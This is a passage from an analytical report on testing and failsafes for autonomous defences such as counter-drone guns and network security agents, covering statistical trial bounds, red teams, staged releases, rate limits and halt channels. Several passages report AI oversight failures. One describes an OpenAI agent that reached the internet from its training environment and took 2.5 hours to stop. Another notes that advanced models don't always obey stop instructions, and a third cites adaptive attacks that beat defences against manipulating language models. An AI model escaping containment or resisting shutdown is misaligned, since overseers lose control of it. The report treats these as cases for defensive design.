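| Limited release | One gun goes live, with a narrow firing arc | The software may isolate 50 laptops | Problems that appear only at full scale |
| Retesting | Engineers repeat the trials after each change | The same | Side effects that the old trials don't cover |

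A simulator can run thousands of drone raids overnight, while a test range may manage ten a day. Engineers therefore use the range partly to check the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the guns will miss 5% of drones in rain, but they miss 20% in rain on the range, its results for raids in rain are of little use, however many it runs.

Shadow mode is most useful for measuring false alarms, because friendly aircraft fly past the base every day but a raid may not come for months. It is much less useful for showing how an intruder would react to losing access to a laptop, because the software never disconnects one in this mode.

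The Pentagon is introducing some new counter-drone weapons in stages. It tested a high-energy laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico this year, and the Federal Aviation Administration concluded that the laser posed minimal risk to air traffic. It will next pilot four laser and microwave weapons in an operational environment, according to *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026). The announcement doesn't describe these weapons as autonomous, but the same sequence would suit autonomous weapons.

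Realistic trials can be too dangerous for a crew. To test a ship's last-resort defences, the US Navy has to fire missiles or fly target drones almost straight at the ship, so it uses a remotely controlled ship with nobody on board. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged the Navy to decide whether to keep this capability.

### How many trials are enough

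Even a perfect test record leaves room for errors. If the guns have a true error rate of $p$ per trial, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the guns wrongly engage fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to about 47,000.

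| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Time for the clean trials, at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 57 years |

These times assume that testing continues day and night. An error rate of one in 10,000 isn't a very demanding standard. If 50 friendly aircraft pass the base each day, a gun with that rate would wrongly engage nearly two a year.

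Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software that should fail less than once in a billion hours. A single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see one failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed that if engineers start with no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

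The 3/n rule also makes strong assumptions. The software must stay the same, the testers must notice every error, the trials must resemble real use, and each trial must be independent of the others. A simulator can easily violate the last of these. Suppose that engineers make 30,000 trials by taking 30 recorded raids and varying each one slightly 1,000 times. If results within the same raid have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction gives the effective number of trials as

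$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{30{,}000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 297$$

where $m$ is the number of variations per raid and $\rho$ is the correlation. The engineers have then ruled out an error rate of roughly 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. They would learn more from recording new raids than from adding another 30,000 variations of the old ones.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

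Trials estimate an average. If condition $c$ occurs with probability $q(c)$ and the software fails in it with probability $f(c)$, the overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c q(c)\, f(c)$$

Testers estimate the failure rate for their own choice of $q$, but an enemy can change $q$. For example, the guns might always mistake a helicopter for a drone when a decoy flies at one particular angle to it, which happens by chance in one flight in 100,000. There is only a 26% chance that 30,000 random trials would include it. An enemy who discovers this flaw can fly a decoy at that angle every time, raising the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

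Software that performs far better than people on average can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the program. Testing KataGo against ordinary strong players would not have predicted this result, however many games it played.

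Red teams are the best way to look for these weaknesses, and the Department of Defense directive calls for testing against adaptive adversaries. But if a red team finds nothing, another team, or the same team with more time or better tools, might still find flaws. Comparing two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 are left. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

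The red team must also be able to adapt its attacks to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attempts to manipulate language models. In most of the original tests, almost no attacks had reportedly succeeded. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A security product that uses a language model to judge alerts could well have the same problem, so a buyer should ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks or just replayed a fixed list.

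### How results carry over to new attacks

Canale's simulation of automated cyber defence, described earlier, tested this directly. Of its 26 types of attack, 16 existed when Canale tuned the detection rules, and Canale wrote the other 10 afterwards. The test measured the share of attacks that the complete system, with Gemini 4 making the final judgement, flagged to analysts while raising only a handful of false alarms a day.

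| Test | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- |
| Three simulated periods | 61% |
| Three new periods | 57% |
| Attack types held out from tuning | 17% |

The system coped well with new days but badly with new kinds of attack. A company that tested it only on familiar attacks would expect it to catch nearly 60 of 100, but it might catch only 17 of 100 new kinds. This is strong evidence that tuning can produce misleading test results, though the exact figures apply only to this simulation. Real results could be worse, because the simulation logged every system and gave the detectors complete tables linking people to their devices. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory lacked most of that information, and the detection methods found the red team's activity in them only once within the false-alarm limit. Dotterrer and colleagues similarly found that defensive agents handle unfamiliar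 networks poorly.

Harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too. Canale trained a neural network called MalConv to recognise malicious Windows programs from their raw bytes. It caught 99.92% of malicious programs built with familiar software tools, while wrongly flagging one harmless program in 1,000. Canale then withheld from training all the harmless programs built with Microsoft's tools. When the test included these programs, MalConv could not catch any malicious ones without flagging more than 1% of the harmless ones, because it had learned to recognise the tools rather than signs of malice. At a fixed threshold, the share of harmless programs it sent for further analysis rose from 0.09% to 29.9%. A simpler model that examined each program's structure still caught 99.2% of the malicious ones, so testing with a withheld group can also show which design to buy.

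Training meant to improve a model may make it worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. Canale taught a small language model to judge alerts, and it dismissed 36% of the alerts for real attacks of types it had not seen. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the model dismissed between 43% and 86% of these alerts across six separate runs. Retesting with only familiar attacks could easily miss such a change.

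Test results can also depend on the size of the network. When Canale made the simulated organisation ten times larger, the detectors found half the share of attacks they had found before, for the same number of false alarms. Good results on a small copy of the water company's network may therefore not hold for the national grid.

Organisations can't solve this by testing for longer alone, because attackers will invent methods that did not exist during the tests. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. After each update, some of the old test evidence may no longer apply. A team that changes the guns' software every two weeks and wants 30,000 clean trials of each version would need 780,000 trials a year, which only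 a simulator could provide.

### One flaw in every copy

The average failure rate also doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together. Suppose the water company has 2,000 machines, and its security software crashes each one once every 10,000 nights on average. If the crashes have separate causes, about one machine will fail every five nights, and a technician can restart it. If they all come from one shared flaw, the company could have the same average failure rate but go 27 years without trouble and then lose all 2,000 machines in one night.

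Buying a second product and acting only when the two agree gives less protection if both fail on the same cases, which can happen even when they come from different suppliers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 people each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and ran each version on a million simulated cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but several of them failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict. Separately trained AI models may share even more weaknesses if their developers use similar data. Two products can still be better than one, but multiplying their error rates together is not justified without testing them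 on the same cases.

Systems that work well alone can also fail when used together. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had a Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles. As an Iraqi missile approached, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Jarrett's gun, reportedly in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri, according to the Pentagon's *Depleted Uranium in the Gulf* (2000). Nobody was hurt. Testing the gun and the chaff separately would not have revealed the problem.

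The number of possible interactions grows quickly as systems are added. Two systems make one pair, but twenty make 190, before counting larger groups. For example, one security program might disconnect a server, and another might treat the outage as a sign of attack and disconnect the machines around it. Testers can't try every combination, so it makes sense to begin with systems that share sensors or airspace, or that can disconnect the same machines.

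### The CrowdStrike outage

An ordinary programming error, not a mistaken AI decision, caused the most damaging failure of automated security software so far. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made its software try to read data that wasn't there. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

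CrowdStrike published its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* that August. It describes how the error got through several rounds of testing:

1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields. The code that supplied the inputs provided only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed the missing input. Those rules worked normally on customers' machines for months.
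3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike issued a rule that did check the last field. An automatic validator approved it because the validator also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
4. CrowdStrike sent the rule to customers without a staged release. The software tried to read the twenty-first input, and Windows crashed.

The company found that it had not compared the number of fields with the number of inputs when it built the software, and that the software had no check to stop it reading past the last input. Its tests had covered too few kinds of rule, and its validator contained a logic error. Running the new rule in the real software before release would have exposed the fault at once, but the company had not done this. It had not released such rules in stages either.

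A staged release would have limited the damage even if every test had missed the flaw. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

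A larger first group can reveal rarer flaws. A handful of machines would have exposed this flaw, but by the same 3/n rule, a supplier needs about 3,000 machines to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that crashes one machine in 1,000. The machines should also be varied, since testing on 3,000 identical office laptops would reveal little about flaws that affect pump servers.

Suppliers send out detection rules quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. If CrowdStrike stages a release and holds a rule back for an hour, an intruder using a new method that the rule detects may get into some customers' networks. But in most hours, few customers face any given new method, whereas a faulty rule can crash every machine that receives it. A short delay is therefore usually worth it, and the supplier can shorten it when an attack is already spreading widely.

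### The Pentagon's test office

Independent testers are most useful when the people who build or buy a weapon are in a hurry. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after problems with weapons including the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. He said the office performed redundant work and the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that nine of ten posts were restored in the cyber team, but only five of 19 in the land warfare team.

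The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the dropped programmes had been cancelled or merged, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. GAO found that even with fewer programmes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense reports gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

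The Pentagon's fast-track buying route gets even less scrutiny. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff told GAO that the armed forces might use this route to avoid some tests, though their warning doesn't show that a faulty weapon has reached troops. The directive still requires testing of autonomous weapons bought by any route, but fewer independent people can check whether the armed forces do it.

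Outsiders can also check less, because by 31 July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in August (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Their letter asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

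Hegseth is right that weapons testing can be slow, but there are better ways to speed it up. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a weapon). The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not carried out any of them by August.

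The White House memorandum ordered standard testing methods, which would make it easier to compare suppliers' systems. But officials are required to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum's plan for more computing power is also meant to include an AI test range, but it dropped its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

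The Senate committee's defence bill would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law and have the Pentagon's test office apply them. NOTUS reported that the bill would also make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Both provisions would be useful, but the office needs enough people to do the work, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

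Other orders reward speed more directly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the November version of the counter-drone memo described earlier requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". An official who delays a jammer for two more weeks of testing will have to report a risk, but may not have to report one for approving a badly tested jammer. Requiring officials to record both risks would give them a better reason to get the decision right.

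### Only as good as a person?

Supporters of autonomous defence can object that requiring 30,000 clean trials is unfair. Officers don't have to pass that many, and the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries made fatal mistakes. On this view, testing only needs to show that the software does better than people would, within narrow limits on where and when it may act.

This makes testing much easier. If officers given the same cases wrongly fire at one friendly aircraft in 200, about 600 trials without such an error are enough to show that the guns do better. At ten minutes each, those trials take 100 hours instead of seven months.

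Narrow limits on when a system may act help because testers have fewer situations to cover. A gun that fires only at objects flying low over open sea at 300 metres a second doesn't need thousands of trials with helicopters, which can't fly that fast. This works only if the gun can reliably measure an object's speed, height and position, and something enforces the limits during use.

But a system that outperforms people on average can still have a flaw that an enemy can exploit. The Go program KataGo would easily pass a test of whether it plays better than people, yet it lost nearly every game to a program built to exploit it. People have weaknesses too, but these differ from one officer to the next. If 50 bases use the same software, an enemy who finds a flaw at one base can exploit it at the other 49 until engineers correct it.

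How much this matters depends on what an attacker could gain and how much damage one flaw could do. Outperforming the analysts is a reasonable standard for software that isolates office laptops. An attacker gains little by tricking the software into disconnecting a laptop, a technician can reconnect it, and a cap limits the damage from a shared flaw. Outperforming the crew is probably also enough for a ship's guns against fast missiles in empty waters, where the crew may have no time to decide and there is little else to hit.

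A low average error rate isn't enough for pump servers, or for guns near the medical helicopter's route, because an enemy has good reason to provoke a mistake there and the average is little guide to how easily they could. The software should also have to withstand a red team that knows how it works and has months to attack it. Even then, 600 trials without an error would be consistent with a wrongful shot at one friendly aircraft in 200. With 50 flights a day, that could mean one every four days.

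## Whether failsafes work when a system is under attack

Guns that may shoot at a friendly aircraft every few days, even after passing their tests, need failsafes to limit the harm. Failsafes often work well when the cause is an accident, but they are less dependable against an attacker, who may want the failsafe to shut the defence down.

### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose the water company's security agent starts isolating healthy machines at five a second. An analyst notices after 60 seconds, and the halt takes effect 35 seconds later. The number of machines cut off by then is

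$$N = r\,(t_{notice} + t_{halt}) = 5 \times (60 + 35) = 475$$

where $r$ is the number of isolations per second.

| Change | Machines cut off |
| --- | --- |
| None | 475 |
| The halt works instantly | 300 |
| The analyst notices after 30 seconds | 325 |
| Both | 150 |
| The agent may isolate one machine every 10 seconds | 9 |

Even a perfect stop button leaves 300 machines offline, because it does nothing until somebody notices the problem and presses it. A rate limit works from the first second, before anyone has noticed the problem.

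The limit also slows the agent down when it is right. If 300 machines really have ransomware, isolating them at this rate takes 50 minutes. A "token bucket" reduces the delay. The agent gains one token every 10 seconds, can save up to 20, and uses one for each isolation. It can then isolate the first 20 infected machines immediately, but a mistaken agent still cuts off only 29 machines in the 95 seconds before the halt.

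Guns need similar limits. The Phalanx, the automatic ship's gun that hit the USS Missouri in 1991, can fire 75 rounds a second, so if an officer takes four seconds to stop it, it can fire 300 rounds in that time. A limit of 60 rounds per burst would stop it after 0.8 seconds. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun swung out of line during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa, and killed nine soldiers with a short burst. Officials blamed a mechanical fault. Nobody could have pressed a stop control in time, but a solid block on the mounting might have kept the barrel from turning towards the soldiers.

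### A simple controller behind a complex one

Software that enforces its own limits may also break them, so engineers often put the limits in a separate and much simpler program. They call this run-time assurance. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the basic design:

1. A complex controller, which engineers can't fully verify, proposes an action.
2. A simple monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
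3. If the system could still recover from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are correct, even if the complex controller contains a neural network that nobody fully understands.

The monitor has to intervene early enough. Suppose a gun is turning towards a hospital at $\omega$ = 100 degrees a second. The monitor takes $t$ = 0.02 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the gun by $a$ = 500 degrees a second every second. The gun will turn through a further

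$$\omega t + \frac{\omega^2}{2a} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ degrees}$$

before it stops, so the monitor must apply the brakes at least 12 degrees before the barrel points at the hospital.

At the water company, the monitor could be a short program that checks each proposed isolation against a list of pump servers and a rate limit. It should run on a machine that the agent can't alter.

A second AI model would be a more flexible monitor, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem gives a formula for this, which applies to any pair of a system and its checker:

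$$P_{esc} = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b, t)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the system makes an error in a given situation, $t$ is the chance that the checker misses it, and $P_{esc}$ is the share of cases that end in an uncaught error. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors on average. If the chance of an error is unrelated to the chance of missing it, 0.1% of cases end in an uncaught error. But if all the system's errors happen during data migrations, when the checker misses 90% of them, the figure is 0.9%, nine times as high. A fixed list of pump servers doesn't have this weakness, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

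The best-documented success of automatic takeover is probably the collision-avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved at least ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a turn over Arizona in 2016. This is excellent evidence that automatic takeover can work, but the system only has to avoid fixed terrain. Monitoring a system that must tell a helicopter from a decoy is much harder, because targets move and decoys are designed to deceive.

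### Losing contact

A system that loses contact with its operator can carry on, wait, return home or shut down. The Department of Defense directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if they lose contact.

Such rules sometimes fail even without an attack. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its control link. It should have flown back to base, but because of a software fault it kept going and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. In 2009 operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down before it could leave the country.

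As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, and the turbine manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity under their own automatic controls, which was the right response to losing the connection.

One common failsafe stops a system unless it regularly receives permission to continue. If each permission lasts 10 seconds, a faulty system that has lost contact stops within 10 seconds, but an enemy can also stop a working system by jamming the link for only 10 seconds. If each permission lasts an hour, the enemy has to jam the link for up to an hour, but a faulty system may run for just as long. The designer has to trade one risk against the other unless the link is hard to jam. That is fairly easy to arrange at a fixed base, where a buried cable can connect the guns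 to the officer.

### Weapons that switch themselves off

Self-deactivation needs no communications link. A 1907 treaty banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. Modern rules on anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery require at least 90% to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Meeting the 120-day limit depends on a backup, usually a battery that runs down, to disable mines that fail to destroy themselves.

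An enemy can't jam a failsafe that relies on a battery running out. The same idea works over much shorter periods. The land version of the Phalanx fires shells that explode in the air if they miss, which protects people beneath the line of fire. Crews can give the British Brimstone missile an area to search for vehicles, and it destroys itself if it finds none there.

But a timer runs out regardless of what is happening. It may leave a mine active while a school bus passes, or switch off a gun in the middle of a raid. The water company could make every isolation of a machine expire after an hour, so that a mistaken one ends even if nobody can log in. But an attacker whose ransomware can lie dormant for an hour would then get the machine back.

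### Undoing the action

Rollback works best when engineers know which change caused a problem and still have the previous version. In July 2025, OpenAI installed a faulty code change on a system that managed some of its models. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that engineers quickly reversed it. One model had high error rates for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had them for about 35.

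A mistake is much harder to correct if it also disables the means of correcting it. In April 2010 the security company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a virus. Many computers lost their network connection and kept restarting, so they couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand. The same happened to many machines in the CrowdStrike outage.

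Kang and colleagues would therefore require every rollback plan to list its dependencies, the access rights it needs, the order of restoration and how to check the result. Such a list might show the water company that it can't reconnect its login server without using that same server. Attackers also look for these dependencies. In a 2024 Sophos survey, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had also targeted their backups.

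Leaving a safe state can itself cause an accident. OpenAI's status page describes an outage in which a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several models' servers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

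Security software could easily do the same. If the water company pauses its agent for an hour while alarms continue, 300 isolations may be queued when somebody switches it back on, many of them for machines that technicians have already cleaned. The agent should discard the queue, check each machine again and resume slowly.

### OpenAI's halt system

The last resort is for a person to order the system to stop, which can take far longer than it should. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from its closed training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, connects the case with a push by US lawmakers for AI kill switches. OpenAI already had a kill switch, but it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In two and a half hours, an agent isolating five machines a second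 would cut off 45,000, compared with 900 under the limit of one every 10 seconds.

In November OpenAI described a central system that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it covers training, evaluation and data processing, and works together with software that monitors the models' behaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

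1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of a model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for computing time to produce output, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

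The halt should take no more than 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache in the permission check, which presumably lets the software rely on a recently granted permission for a short time instead of checking again. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

Advanced AI models don't always comply with an instruction to stop, so a halt should work without their cooperation. OpenAI's does, because it withholds computing time. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September, would require its models to cooperate by accepting shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reported that Microsoft was not yet using the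 code in training and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide the development of models from 2027. The requirement is sensible, but nobody can yet measure its effect, so a base or a water company should treat it as an addition to an external halt.

OpenAI's figure leaves out two things that matter for defence. First, it counts from the decision to intervene, so it excludes the time before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI shortens that time in one important case. Monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Second, halting a model's output doesn't by itself stop a program that the model has already started. If the water company's agent has launched a script that isolates machines, the company has to stop the script too.

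Thirty-five seconds is far too long for guns. A Phalanx firing continuously would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, and 35 seconds is all the time available in the raid by twenty drones.

### More than one way to stop

Kang and colleagues want operators to have at least two independent channels for putting security software into its halt state. They add that halting must reduce the software's authority without opening new routes for attackers. These two aims conflict somewhat. Suppose each channel fails 5% of the time during an attack, and an attacker has a 2% chance of forging a halt order on each. If the channels are independent, the results are:

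| Rule | A real halt order fails | A forged halt order succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel only | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two channels is enough | 0.25% | 4% |
| Both channels must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% |

Whether a halt should require one channel or both depends on how much harm a forged halt would do. For office laptops, either channel should be enough to order a halt, because a forged one does limited harm while analysts can still isolate machines themselves. A forged halt during a raid could stop every gun from firing, so it makes sense to let either channel block fire in one direction but require both to shut down the whole defence.

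The channels also have to be independent in practice. On 4 October 2021 Facebook disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The company's *More details about the October 4 outage* attributes this to a maintenance command that disconnected its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook then made themselves unreachable, because a failsafe treated losing the data centres as a sign of a bad connection. Engineers couldn't use the normal network or the separate one meant for emergencies, and physical security slowed them down when they went to the data centres.

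A mistaken command, with no attacker involved, got past one failsafe, set off another, and cut the channel for repairing the damage. The safest way to test a second channel for halting a system is therefore to switch off the first channel and everything it depends on, then check whether the second can still halt the system.

### When stopping is the harm

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks every request from the models Control Room covers until Control Room is working again. This is a good choice for research because OpenAI loses only some time and money during a pause. The same rule at the base would let an enemy disable the guns by breaking the halt system.

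Leaving a defensive weapon inactive can be fatal. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby, which was the safe setting for friendly aircraft but left the gun unable to fire at the missiles. The following year, also in the Gulf, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for an attacking fighter.

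Engineers distinguish systems that fail to inactivity from those that must keep working in some reduced form, which they call fail-operational. Most defences need some of each:

| Situation | Harm from stopping | A better safe state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns on a quiet afternoon | Almost none | Hold fire |
| Guns during a raid | Drones hit the base | A simpler controller fires only in directions that are clear of friendly aircraft |
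| Security agent on office laptops | Ransomware may spread | No new isolations by the agent; slow down file changes and call an analyst |
| Security agent on pump servers | An intruder may reach the pumps | Disconnect the pumps from the office network and run them locally |

If a failsafe hands the guns to a human crew during a raid, the handover has to be quick. If 35 seconds are available and the crew needs 20 to take over, the remaining 15 are enough for only one 8-second decision. A crew that has followed the raid from the start can do much better. A verified backup controller could take over in a fraction of a second, though it would probably hit fewer drones than the software it replaces.

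False alarms from the failsafe itself also matter. Suppose the guns' software develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor always catches it but also reports a fault that isn't there once in 1,000 hours. Then only one report in eleven is real. Stopping reduces expected harm if

$$qF > S$$

where $q$ is the chance that the fault is real, $F$ is the harm from letting faulty guns continue and $S$ is the harm from silencing them. On a quiet afternoon $S$ is close to zero, so the guns should stop at every report. During a raid they should stop completely only if $F$ is more than eleven times $S$.

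The right safe state therefore depends on whether an attack is under way, and an enemy can fake that too. If the guns are set to ignore most fault reports during a raid, an enemy can send a few cheap drones to trigger that setting and then try to make the guns shoot at the helicopter. It would be safer to let the guns ignore doubtful fault reports but never the block on the helicopter's route.

### Attackers who trigger the failsafe

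Attackers can sometimes benefit from triggering a failsafe that works as designed. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which made it switch to autopilot and head home, and had then sent false satellite-navigation signals to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has proved the Iranian account. But misdirecting a drone with false signals is feasible. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a hovering drone descend.

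Defenders can also use false signals to trigger a drone's failsafes. C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, reported in *Above Us Only Stars* (2019) that false GPS signals near Russian government sites often made receivers register their location as an airport. Many commercial drones are programmed not to fly near airports, so the signals were probably meant to keep drones away from officials.

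Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to remove the failsafe. A drone that returns home when it loses its link is useless against an enemy who jams every link. Both sides in Ukraine have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in contact, and with drones that find the target by themselves. The cable is better for human control, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no link, so nobody could have recalled it.

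On a network, attackers can trigger failsafes with false alarms. Suppose the water company suspends automatic isolation of file servers whenever the software has wrongly isolated three of them. An intruder could imitate ransomware on three file servers, wait for the company to suspend isolation under its own rule, and then start the real ransomware there.

Several design choices make this less rewarding:

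- A drone can compare satellite navigation with its own motion sensors and ignore a position that jumps by 30 km.
- Halt orders can carry a cryptographic signature and a time, so that an attacker can't invent an order or replay an old one.
- A failsafe can restrict one gun or one part of the network at a time.
- The company can treat each suspension as a possible sign of attack and call in more analysts while it lasts.

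The fourth is the cheapest and perhaps the most neglected. When a failsafe stops part of the defence, that is useful information whatever the cause, and an intruder who relies on the shutdown benefits if nobody investigates it.

Even with these measures, a failsafe that stops the system more readily is easier for an attacker to trigger on purpose, while making it harder to trigger lets some real faults continue. Rate limits and blocked firing angles are less of a problem than stop controls because triggering them leaves the rest of the defence running. An attacker can still exploit them by using up the permitted actions or approaching from the blocked direction.

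### Who should hold the stop control

The operator is closest to the event and can usually act fastest. The officer at the base can hear the helicopter's crew on the radio and block the guns within seconds, but may not know that the same software has misfired at two other bases that morning. A commander may know this, but takes longer to reach the controls and may lose contact with the base if the area is jammed.

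The vendor often learns of a flaw first, because it receives reports from every customer. It could protect 50 bases with one order, but an attacker who broke into its network could disarm them the same way. The hackers who disabled the satellite modems in 2022 did much the same thing by sending ordinary management commands through the network of Viasat, which ran the service. A vendor may also have commercial or political reasons to stop a system, so Memorandum 11 bars vendors from disabling AI that American forces depend on.

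Kang and colleagues divide these powers for security software between the organisation that uses it and the vendor. The organisation can put the software into a safe state or suspend its authority. The vendor can issue urgent updates, warn that the software's behaviour is drifting and withdraw a faulty response plan. This division makes sense for the water company, which is answerable for the city's supply and bears the consequences of a halt. Ghanem argues that people must keep the final power to halt, because an attacker may have compromised every automatic check.

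An analyst should be able to act alone to stop the agent from isolating more laptops, but restarting it should require a second person who has checked why it stopped. At the base, the officer should be able to block fire in any direction immediately. Shutting down every gun during a raid should require the commander's agreement if there is time to get it, and the officer should know beforehand what to do if there isn't.

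## Whether slower human decisions prevent escalation

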